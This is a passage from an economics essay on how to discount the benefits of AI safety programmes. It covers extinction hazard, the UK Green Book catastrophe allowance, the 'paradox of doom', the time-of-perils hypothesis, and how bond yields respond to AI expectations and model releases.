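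Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly probability of extinction, h, known as the extinction hazard. The probability of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t, which is close to e^(−ht) when h is small. Wellbeing in year t exists only if humanity lasts that long, so its expected value shrinks by the same factor. With pure time preference as well, the weight on year t is

e^(−δt) · e^(−ht) = e^(−(δ+h)t).

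One percentage point of hazard therefore lowers the weight on the future exactly as much as one percentage point of impatience. If wellbeing is u in every year, the expected value of the whole future is

W = u/(δ + h).

With δ at 1%, the future is worth 100 years of wellbeing if there is no hazard and 50 years if the hazard is 1%.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) points out that the extinction hazard is a probability, while pure time preference is a value judgement. Someone can reject that judgement and still discount for extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern did so in the Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on climate change, which discounts future wellbeing at 0.1% a year solely because humanity might not survive.

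A yearly hazard sounds small until it builds up. If S is the probability of surviving T years, the equivalent constant hazard is −ln(S)/T. Freeman and Groom use this formula to compare three published figures:

| Origin of the figure | Yearly hazard | Chance of extinction within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Even odds for the century, from the astronomer Martin Rees | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
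| The economist David Newbery | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Rees's figure doesn't really belong in the table, because he gave civilisation at best even odds of reaching 2100 "without a serious setback", and most serious setbacks would leave survivors. The risk of a setback with survivors would lower the risk-free rate, whereas the risk of extinction raises it.

### The catastrophe allowance in the Green Book

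The Green Book is the British government's manual for appraising public projects. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the supplementary guidance issued in February 2026, sets out these rates for the first thirty years:

| Component | Standard rate | Rate for health and life |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophic risk | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Wealth effect | 2.0% | none |
| **Total** | **3.5%** | **1.5%** |

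The health rate leaves out the wealth effect because an extra year of life does not bring people less wellbeing as they get richer. The same reasoning applies when survival is valued directly. The catastrophe allowance makes up two-thirds of the remaining rate. A life saved in thirty years counts for 64% of a life saved today, and would count for 86% without the allowance.

The allowance dates from 2003, and the evidence for it was weak from the start. Freeman and Groom traced the 1% to four studies, three of which measured the risk that an individual dies. One of them used the British death rate in 1975, which was 1.18%. Only Newbery's figure was meant to measure the risk of human extinction, and its similarity to the individual death rates is a coincidence. A population can survive a 1% annual death rate because others are born, but a 1% annual extinction risk makes it more likely than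 not that nobody will be left in a century.

Freeman and Groom imagine two societies to show why individual deaths should not affect a government's discount rate. Both have constant populations and equal wellbeing at every date, but everybody dies at 65 in one and at 70 in the other, with a newborn replacing each person who dies. A rate based on individual mortality would give less weight to the first society's future only because different people would be enjoying it.

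In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended a standard rate of 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and a 1% premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. They would keep the 1% but stop justifying it by extinction or mortality. They would also abolish the separate health rate and let the money value of health grow over time instead. The government cut the headline rate to 3% that autumn, and the University of York (2026) reported that ministers had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The February figures for health and catastrophe may therefore be out of date.

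Others criticize the health rate for different reasons. In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, York Health Economics Consortium's discussion of the cut, Hayden Holmes notes that people cannot save or trade health as they do money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier when they are old.

### Should the allowance apply to preventing catastrophe?

Including an allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate makes sense for a bridge. If humanity dies out in 2045, nobody will cross the bridge in 2046, and building it does not change the chance of extinction. A programme to prevent extinction is different because it reduces that chance.

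HM Treasury describes the risk allowance in its discount rate as covering unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters with no direct connection to the project. An appraisal of AI safety has to include the risk from AI, so the discount rate should not include it as well. Other dangers, such as a nuclear war, could still wipe out the benefits, so a smaller allowance for them is appropriate.

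Suppose the total hazard is 1% a year, of which 0.6 percentage points come from AI, and a programme would permanently remove the AI part. With δ at 1%, the value of the future rises from 50u to 71.4u, a gain of 21.4u. An analyst who multiplied the yearly reduction in risk by the old value of the future, then discounted at the old rate of 2%, would get only 15u. This understates the gain because it values the future as if the people the programme saves still faced the AI risk it removed.

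Leaving the allowance in matters less over short periods. At the February 2026 rates, it reduces the value of a benefit by about 9% if the benefit is ten years away and by about 25% if it is thirty years away.

Freeman and Groom reach the same conclusion on more general grounds. Adding a hazard to the discount rate is a reasonable shortcut only if the hazard is small, constant and unaffected by policy. Otherwise, analysts should model the probability of survival explicitly.

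For disasters with survivors, Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which pay off most when society is in serious trouble. The half-point reduction from the 2% risk-free rate is a negative risk premium. An AI safety programme that protected the power grid could qualify, if the Treasury agreed. But the premium reflects the high value of goods to people who have become poor, so it doesn't justify a low rate for preventing extinction.

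### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that extinction risk discourages people from preventing extinction. In their model, each person has a constant yearly chance of dying, m, and humanity has a constant yearly chance of extinction, h. These two risks are the only sources of impatience in the model.

They start with a selfish individual. They take the probability that a life ends in each year, multiply it by all the wellbeing up to that year, and add up the results. Wellbeing in year t appears in every life that lasts at least that long, so its total weight is the probability of still being alive:

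(1 − h)^t · (1 − m)^t.

A selfish person does not care which of the two risks is fatal, and discounts at roughly h + m.

Someone who cares about descendants has a different weight. If the birth rate is b, a family grows by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m) each year for as long as humanity survives. The weight on year t becomes

(1 − h)^t · (1 − m)^t · (1 + b)^t.

When births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and only extinction risk remains. Parents can expect their children to enjoy the future even if they do not live to see it, but having more children does not protect a family against human extinction.

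Growiec and Prettner also take the perspective of a gene. A death removes a whole genome, while a birth passes on slightly less than half of one parent's, so births only partly offset deaths. The next table shows approximate discount rates with a constant population and a death rate of 1%. Its gene row assumes that births offset half the effect of deaths.

| Perspective | Discount rate if h is 0.1% | If h is 1% |
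|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Gene | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Family or government | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Everyone's discount rate rises by 0.9 percentage points, but the proportional increase is greatest for those who care most about future people. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who become more worried about extinction will also become more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. Less prevention makes extinction more likely, which makes people even more impatient.

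They allow one exception: if people believe that a particular measure will work, such as certain kinds of safety research or a pause in developing dangerous AI, they can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception is much wider than it looks, because any programme worth considering is one that people think has some chance of reducing the risk, and its value should include the longer future it makes possible. The paradox applies straightforwardly only to investments that don't change the risk, such as the bridge.

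The paper's model also does not include a decision about prevention. Growiec and Prettner derive how people discount a future with a given hazard, then infer how willing those people would be to change the hazard, but this inference requires a separate calculation.

### When a higher hazard makes prevention less valuable

Under the formula W = u/(δ + h), a small permanent reduction in the hazard h raises W by u/(δ + h)² per unit of reduction. With δ at 1%, that is about 8,260u when the hazard is 0.1% but only 2,500u when it is 1%, so Growiec and Prettner are right on this measure.

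However, removing the hazard altogether raises W from u/(δ + h) to u/δ. The gain is 9u when the hazard is 0.1% and 50u when it is 1%, so removing the hazard is worth much more in the more dangerous world. The following table gives these results in years of present wellbeing and adds some higher hazards.

| Yearly hazard | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the hazard by 0.01 points | By a tenth | Entirely |
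|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.9 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 50.0 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 50.0 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 83.3 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90.9 |

Cutting the hazard by a fixed amount is worth less in a more dangerous world because the people it saves will probably die in a later catastrophe. Eliminating the hazard is worth more in such a world because it also prevents those later catastrophes. Cutting the hazard by one-tenth has both effects, and its value is highest when the hazard is about equal to δ.

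The relevant column depends on what safety work does. If a research team can find and fix a certain number of flaws that each add a fixed amount to the hazard, the paradox holds. If the team develops a method that makes every AI system somewhat safer, a proportional cut describes the effect better, and a rise in the hazard from 0.1% to 1% triples the value of the work.

The paradox is also a poor explanation of why societies spend so little on prevention. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of 33% a year in experiments on individuals, and typical rates of about 5% in models of whole economies. If people already discount at 33%, raising the hazard from 0.1% to 1% lowers the value of a small permanent cut in the hazard by only 5%. With a 5% discount rate, the same increase lowers it by 28%. Growiec and Prettner also say that governments mostly behave as if extinction risk were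 zero. If so, the risk cannot be what makes them impatient.

### A risk that comes only once

The formula so far assumes that the danger returns every year. Suppose instead that AI brings a single chance of extinction, q, in ten years' time, and that survivors then face only a background hazard of 0.1%. With δ at 1%, removing the AI risk is worth

q · e^(−0.11) · 90.9u, or about 81u × q.

The discount does not include q, because anyone who survives past the tenth year no longer faces the AI risk. Removing q is worth 0.8 years of wellbeing if q is 1% and 8.1 years if q is 10%. Lowering q by one percentage point is worth 0.8 years in both cases, so the paradox disappears.

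A one-off risk still makes people less willing to invest in other things. If q is 10%, the expected benefits of a bridge fall by 10% from the tenth year onwards. For a benefit that arrives just after the danger, this is equivalent to adding 1.05 percentage points to the discount rate, about as much as the Green Book's catastrophe allowance. The equivalent addition is 0.35 points for a benefit thirty years away and 0.1 points for one a century away. A constant yearly rate therefore represents a one-off risk badly, even for a bridge.

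Growiec and Prettner show that extinction risk makes people more impatient, but being more impatient about ordinary investments does not imply caring less about survival. People who come to fear AI could therefore reasonably save less for retirement and spend more on AI safety.

### Is AI a temporary danger?

The "time of perils", an expression associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the idea that humanity is passing through a short dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this idea requires the sum of all future hazards to be finite, because the probability of surviving for ever depends on that sum and is otherwise zero. A constant hazard of 1% a year eventually makes extinction certain. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every twenty years, the total chance of extinction is 25%.

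The philosopher David Thorstad objects that a high risk today makes mitigation less valuable if the risk persists. The objection is strongest when there is no pure time preference. With wellbeing u per year and a constant annual extinction risk h, the future is worth u/h. Eliminating the risk for one year saves that future with probability h, so the gain is h × u/h, or one year of wellbeing, however large the hazard. People who claim both that current risks are high and that reducing them is enormously valuable therefore need to assume or show that we live in a "time of perils", after which risk will fall sharply. Thorstad thinks they have mostly assumed it.

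Trammell and Aschenbrenner report this criticism and give an economic reason to expect risk to rise with income and then fall. A planner accepts risky technologies while people are poor and extra consumption is very valuable, then gives up more consumption for safety as they get richer. If marginal utility falls fast enough, the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving in the long run.

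This shows that a time of perils is possible even if every new technology is dangerous in itself, but it is weaker evidence that we are living in one. The mechanism requires someone who can restrict dangerous technology and chooses to, whereas AI developers compete with one another and bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. The model also does not show how long the dangerous period would last.

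Trammell and Aschenbrenner separately consider risks that come from developing a technology, not from having it. Each new technology is then like an experiment that might go wrong. This probably best describes losing control of the first AI systems more capable than people, and it makes the risk a one-off. But developers may run many such experiments as they build more powerful systems, and somebody could misuse a well-behaved system in any year. In Growiec and Prettner's AI takeover scenarios, an AI whose goals are good at first can also go wrong later.

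The hazard from AI most plausibly peaks temporarily, then settles at a lower level that persists. The one-off calculation is then the right starting point for a programme aimed at a particular transition, but the later hazard affects how much future the programme saves. Suppose humanity has just survived a transition and faces a hazard of 1% a year for the rest of the dangerous period and 0.1% a year afterwards. The table shows how many years of wellbeing its future is worth.

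| Further length of the dangerous period | δ = 1% | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 1,000 |
| 10 years | 83 | 914 |
| 50 years | 65 | 646 |
| 100 years | 56 | 431 |
| For ever | 50 | 100 |

Accepting the time of perils hypothesis changes the value of survival by less than a factor of two if the rate of pure time preference, δ, is 1%, but by a factor of ten if δ is zero.

### Counting future generations

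These calculations give people not yet born the same weight as people alive today, apart from δ. A government might instead count only the present population, as Jones does. The discount rate should then include the mortality of the people in that population, which adds about 2.5 percentage points if they have forty years left on average.

A government might also give extra weight to a larger future population. Growiec and Prettner let this weight vary from zero, where only average wellbeing at each date counts, to full weight, where total wellbeing counts and population growth is subtracted from the discount rate. The next table repeats the earlier test under four assumptions, where u is the yearly wellbeing of the present population.

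| Who counts | Small permanent cut, per unit, h = 0.1% | Same, h = 1% | Removing the hazard, h = 0.1% | Same, h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, δ = 1% | 770u | 490u | 0.8u | 6.3u |
| All generations, constant population, δ = 1% | 8,260u | 2,500u | 9u | 50u |
| All generations, population growing by 0.5% a year, δ = 1% | 27,800u | 4,400u | 33u | 133u |
| All generations, constant population, δ = 0 | 1,000,000u | 10,000u | infinite | infinite |

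Counting more of the future raises every estimate, but it also strengthens the paradox that a small permanent cut in the hazard is worth less when the hazard is higher. When the hazard rises from 0.1% to 1%, the value of such a cut falls by about a third if only present people count, and by 99% if all generations count equally. The fall is larger in the second case because a permanent hazard lowers the expected value of the distant future the most.

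This is why zero pure time preference does not settle the question. Halstead (2023), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, describes it as the economic form of longtermism, the view that influencing the future thousands of years from now is a moral priority. Setting δ to zero removes one reason for neglecting that future but does not make it more likely to exist. Even at Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. HM Treasury's guidance also keeps a discount for catastrophe. For projects that run beyond fifty years, it asks officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, which lowers the starting rate from 3.5% to 3% but retains the 1% for catastrophe.

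The infinite values in the last row depend on the assumption of a perfectly safe future. Even if every danger from human activity were removed, natural ones such as asteroids would remain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that upper limit, the future would be worth 870,000 years of present wellbeing, which is finite but still large enough to dominate any calculation with δ at zero.

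Uncertainty about the hazard weakens Thorstad's objection, because analysts should average the value of the future over the possible hazards instead of averaging the hazards first. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the hazard stays at 1% a year forever and a 10% chance that it soon falls to 0.01%. With δ at zero, surviving is worth an expected 1,090 years of wellbeing or so, compared with 111 using the average hazard. Over 90% of the expected value comes from the unlikely safe future. Someone who rejects pure time preference can therefore think the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely and still value mitigation highly, but the result depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. With δ at 1%, the two methods give similar values of 55 and 53 years.

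A government that counts only people alive today can largely ignore the dispute over the later hazard. Surviving an AI transition is worth about 28 years of wellbeing to those people if that hazard is 0.1%, and 22 years if it is 1%.

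## Whether the risk-free rate is low when AI may transform the economy

Extinction risk and fast growth make people less willing to save ordinary goods for the future, so both raise the risk-free rate, which premise 4 requires to be low. If the rate is high, a safety programme gets a high discount rate even when its benefits are unrelated to the economy.

Adding the yearly extinction hazard, h, to the earlier formula for lognormal growth gives

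r_f = δ + h + γμ − ½γ²σ².

The hazard appears because a safe payoff is worth nothing to anyone after extinction. With δ at 1%, γ at 2 and σ at 2%, the risk-free rate is:

| Expected growth, μ | No extinction hazard | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 10.9% | 11.9% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 20.9% | 21.9% | 25.9% |

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, an expected $1 million is worth $112,000 today if it arrives in ten years and $1,400 if it arrives in thirty. The same values apply to a programme whose payoff depends on a coin toss, because a payoff uncorrelated with consumption growth is discounted at the risk-free rate, whether that rate is high or low.

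### Uncertainty about growth

The table treats average growth as known, but nobody knows how much AI will raise it. That uncertainty leads to precautionary saving, which lowers the risk-free rate through the last term in the formula. If growth varies independently from year to year, the term is small, and growth would need a standard deviation of 32% for the term to cancel the effect of 10% growth.

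Uncertainty about AI is more persistent than that, and it therefore matters more. Suppose growth will be either 2% or 10% a year for the whole period, with no extinction hazard and no yearly fluctuations:

| Chance of 10% growth | Rate calculated from average growth | Correct rate over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
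| 90% | 19.4% | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| 100% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

A safe dollar in thirty years is worth almost nothing in the fast-growing world, so nearly all its value today comes from the slow one. This keeps the long-term rate well below the rate implied by average growth. But the long-term rate cannot fall below 5%, the rate in the slow world, if the only uncertainty is how much richer people will become.

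A lower rate requires some chance that people end up poorer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI halves consumption within ten years, and the remaining 90% is split equally between slow and fast growth. Average consumption rises by 82%, yet the risk-free rate over those ten years is only 3.7%, because more than half the value of a safe dollar comes from the 10% chance that consumption halves. If that is why the rate is low, premise 4 holds but premise 3 fails, because preventing the collapse would bring its benefits when people need money most.

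### The case that AI should raise interest rates

If investors expect AI to transform the economy, that should already affect long-term bond prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider two possibilities: AI that raises global growth above 30% a year, and AI that kills everyone. Expecting either gives people less reason to save, so lenders should demand a higher return. With log utility and pure time preference of 1%, growth of 1% implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

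In January 2023, when long-term real rates were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in a forum post that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it. They prefer bonds to AI shares as evidence because the prospect of transformative AI could raise or lower share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, and faster growth would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

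If there is a 1% chance each year that extinction will prevent savers from ever using their money, they need about one percentage point more interest to save as much as before. This argument doesn't require fear of extinction to make people borrow and spend recklessly, which some people doubt would happen because borrowers who survive still have to repay.

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. They used inflation-linked bonds where these exist, and elsewhere subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, which gave them data from up to 89 countries. They also adjusted for each government's estimated default risk. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53.

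That supports the direction of the effect but suggests it is much smaller than the standard formula implies. With γ at 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% adds 16 percentage points to the risk-free rate. At the average slope in the data, it adds about four. Neither figure is reliable for such a large change, because Chow and colleagues dropped observations in which expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. The 2023 version left unfinished a further test that would have used news about patents to show that growth expectations cause higher rates. The June 2026 version, as Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, still finds a positive correlation across countries, whereas several earlier studies found a weak or negative one.

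The evidence on extinction is less direct. Chow and colleagues cite studies showing that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people faced only their own deaths, and their families and countries would carry on. The closest parallel is a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, which found that people tended to save less where they thought nuclear war was more likely. However, nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and a correlation across 19 countries could have many causes.

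Growth might also fail to raise rates. If people care only about how much they consume relative to others, growth that lifts everyone equally leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before. New products could have a similar effect by giving rich people something worth buying. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes this objection, arguing that economic growth is not a single thing. No one could buy an antibiotic in 1900, so a rich person then might have valued an extra dollar more if antibiotics had existed. In both cases, a low discount rate for future goods would be correct because the goods would still matter to people, although the extinction hazard would still raise the rate.

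### Real yields in 2026

In a March 2026 Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates. Real yields have since risen a good deal. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.91% after inflation on 2 December, up 1.06 percentage points in a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reported a slightly higher figure four days later.

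Longer-term real yields have risen too. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* shows an average yield of 2.58% on inflation-linked bonds in December 2025. By August 2026 the yield was above 3%, close to its highest since 2008, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The 1% to 2% range behind premise 4 dates from 2021. A benefit thirty years away is worth little more than half as much today when discounted at 3% as when discounted at 1%.

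Expectations about AI probably explain only part of the rise in long-term yields. Robertson (2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*) connects the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), analysts at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through expected growth, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits.

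The emphasis on inflation does not fit the bond data well. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that the rise in yields since February has been mostly in real yields. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models in which higher expected short-term interest rates explain much of the rise. Investors may expect higher rates because they expect more growth, or because they expect the Federal Reserve to tighten policy for other reasons.

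If the entire one-year rise in the ten-year yield came from a new belief that AI might raise growth from 2% to 10% for the coming decade, then with γ at 2, investors would have to put the chance of that growth at about 13%. If AI accounted for only a fifth of the rise, the chance would be under 3%. At the flatter slope that Chow and colleagues estimated, the two figures would be 29% and 6%. A belief that the yearly risk of extinction is about 1% would explain the whole rise equally well, and we cannot use the bond market to distinguish between these beliefs.

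### How yields move when companies release AI models

Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell, on average, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The simple theory predicts that good news about AI should raise them. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted at least six weeks after the release. Much of it came in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because outside experts often had early access. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had expected to find growth expectations rising and found the decline "very, very surprising".

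Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often declines this large would occur by chance. In one test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same year, repeating this 5,000 times. In another, they kept the real dates and shifted the yield record forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days.

They also classified releases as good or bad news using Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. They counted a release as good news if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date, and as bad news if it moved later. The next table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

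| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 4% | 13% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8% | 15% |
| 17 with good news | Random dates | 0.7% | 4% |
| 17 with good news | Shifted yields | 3% | 12% |
| 13 with bad news | Random dates | 98% | 74% |
| 13 with bad news | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

(The second test leaves out releases after 7 July 2025, because it needs 199 days of later data.)

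The evidence is fairly strong for good news over the shorter period and weak for bad news over either period. Omitting any one release makes little difference, but omitting certain pairs or trios removes statistical significance. The result also holds when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they draw the random dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings or inflation announcements.

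Overlap between releases is a bigger weakness. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so every trading day that year is within 30 trading days of a release. The regression is meant to separate the overlapping effects, but there are few ordinary days to compare them with.

The difference between the responses to good and bad news is also puzzling, because if impressive releases lower yields, disappointing ones should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases were not really bad news. Around the 13 dates of those releases, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040, although they also came to expect general AI somewhat later.

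### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

The simplest explanation is that investors expect AI to slow growth. With γ at 2, a representative-agent model implies that the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. The second number is twice the first because the model multiplies growth, but not the probability, by γ when calculating the interest rate.

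Neither explanation is convincing when its effects are added up over 30 releases. One implies that expected growth fell by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of the normal growth rate in rich countries. The other implies that the yearly probability of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 percentage points, so investors must have initially put it at 2.93% or higher. A yearly probability of 2.93% amounts to a 25% chance within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the low real yields of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi themselves regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

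Greater uncertainty would also lower yields through precautionary saving, but Andrews and Farboodi estimate that it played little part. Their estimate assumes that consumption is lognormal, which gives almost no probability to the rare collapses that matter most for precautionary saving.

Another possibility is that investors expect AI to raise growth, but not for the people who buy safe bonds. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens workers' wages, workers will want safe assets, and their demand will push yields down. Ricardo Caballero has proposed a related mechanism that works even if AI makes no one poorer. Wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so if they receive most of the gains from AI, total saving rises and interest rates fall.

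The last explanation, which Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron give in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), is that faster growth makes government debt safer. American tax revenue rises slightly faster than income, while most government spending hardly responds to growth over a decade. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if Congress used the gains to cut taxes, as it did in the early 2000s.

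Their calculation assumes that the true risk-free rate rises as productivity grows faster. Government yields still fall in the calculation, because the improvement in public finances outweighs the higher rate. If they are right, the declines in yields around AI releases do not support premise 4. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if they were right.

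Andrews and Farboodi also report a result from Daniel Björkegren, who extended an earlier version of their study to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell when companies released closed models but rose when they released open ones. This fits the idea that closed models concentrate the gains from AI while open ones spread them. It would also fit a belief that open models make a catastrophe more likely because developers cannot withdraw them. A higher extinction hazard raises yields, as widely shared growth does. Given Björkegren's result, it is risky to conclude that AI progress as a whole lowers interest rates based on releases by four companies with closed models.

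### Fast growth with low interest rates

In two recent models, AI could transform the economy while the risk-free rate stays low. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year. The standard formula with γ at 2 and δ at 1% would put the risk-free rate at about 23%. In Maresca's model it falls to near zero, and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. As in the unequal case described above, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, so the people who set the price of safe bonds do not share in the growth.

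This would make premise 4 true, but premise 3 much harder to establish. If shares have a consumption beta of about 3, as Gollier assumes, an equity premium of 20% is nearly 7 percentage points per unit of beta. A safety programme with a beta of only 0.3 would have a discount rate about two points above the risk-free rate, and one with a beta of −0.3 about two points below it. Proponents of a low rate would have to show that the correlation is almost exactly zero in an economy that nobody has yet observed.

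The result also depends on how people expect to gain from AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumed that each household's share of the AI workforce would depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrived. Households in the model therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Maresca has thus derived both very high and very low rates from plausible assumptions about inequality.

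*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the investment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect this to reach $755 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion, or 3.4% of American GDP, in 2027. The companies would lose heavily on this investment unless they became much more productive. Wachter and Wachter calculate that it would break even if productivity in the AI sector rose by a factor of about 2.7, which they call a boom.

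They then add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years by 2030, and a 4% chance every year after that. In the long run, the AI sector becomes almost the whole economy and expected growth is about 7% a year. The next table shows how little this changes the risk-free rate at two levels of risk aversion.

| Booms by 2030 | GDP added by AI | Risk-free rate, γ = 1 | Risk-free rate, γ = 3 | Equity premium, γ = 3 |
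|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 3.9% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| One | 5% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Two | 20% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Three | 58% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| AI becomes the whole economy | – | 5.9% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Two assumptions keep the rate low. First, Wachter and Wachter, like Barro, separate risk aversion (γ) from reluctance to let consumption vary over time, so a percentage point of certain growth adds only one point to the rate, however high γ is. Second, growth comes in rare jumps. In the last row, each boom nearly doubles consumption, and the 4% yearly chance of one adds 3.7 percentage points to expected growth. If that growth were certain, it would raise the rate by 3.7 points, but with γ at 3 the rate rises by about half a point, because in most years no boom comes and people save in case it never does.

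The jumps would limit the increase even in the standard formula. An extra dollar cannot be worth less than nothing after a boom, so a 4% chance of a boom can add at most about 4 percentage points to the rate, no matter how rich it makes people. Smooth growth has no such limit, so someone who expects AI to raise growth steadily to 10% should use a far higher discount rate than someone who expects the same average growth from one sudden breakthrough at an unknown date.

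Wachter and Wachter say their figures understate the effect, because in reality consumption would keep rising for years after each boom. The model also leaves out extinction and treats the companies' investment as a well-informed forecast, though investors have overbuilt before, most recently in telecommunications in the late 1990s.

### Should a government use the market rate?

The best argument for using market rates is opportunity cost. If a government can earn 3% a year above inflation by repaying debt, it should not pay for a project that returns 1%, since it could repay the debt and have more to spend later. This argument is weaker for safety spending than for projects that produce goods, because money saved for later is useless if the catastrophe comes first. A government that postpones $100 million of safety spending for a year will have $103 million to spend. If there is a 5% chance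 that the catastrophe comes during that year, the expected amount it can spend beforehand is only about $98 million. The interest alone would not justify waiting, though waiting could still be right if researchers were likely to learn a lot in the meantime.

Market rates also depend on what investors care about. If people who buy bonds never think about extinction, the market rate leaves out h and is too low for valuing a bridge. If they care only about their own lifetimes, the rate includes their individual risk of dying, which Freeman and Groom would exclude from a government's rate, and is too high for that reason. If both were true, an ignored hazard of 1% and a death rate of 1% would cancel, but nothing in a bond market makes this likely.

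If investors misjudge the risk of extinction, trading will not necessarily correct the error. An investor who expects faster growth can bet on rising interest rates and profit when others come to agree. Someone who expects extinction can profit only if others become afraid while there is still time to use the money. The people with the strongest beliefs about the danger may therefore have little influence on interest rates, and future generations, who cannot trade, have none.

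A government could instead build the rate from its own judgements about δ and γ and its own forecast of growth. That makes the ethical choices explicit but doesn't guarantee a low rate. With γ at 2, even a government with no pure time preference would use a rate of about 20% if it were confident of 10% growth. Forecasting growth is the hard part, and market prices are useful evidence for it because they combine the views of many people who lose money if they are wrong.

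Whichever source a government uses, its discount rate should rest on the same beliefs about AI as its estimate of the danger. An official might be confident that AI will bring 10% growth for the next decade, and fear accidents for that reason. Discounting $1 million of damage prevented ten years from now at today's real yield of 2.95% gives about $750,000. The official's forecast implies a rate of 20.9% and a value of $123,000. Using the market rate would mean accepting investors' view that rapid growth is unlikely when discounting the benefit, but rejecting that view when estimating the risk.
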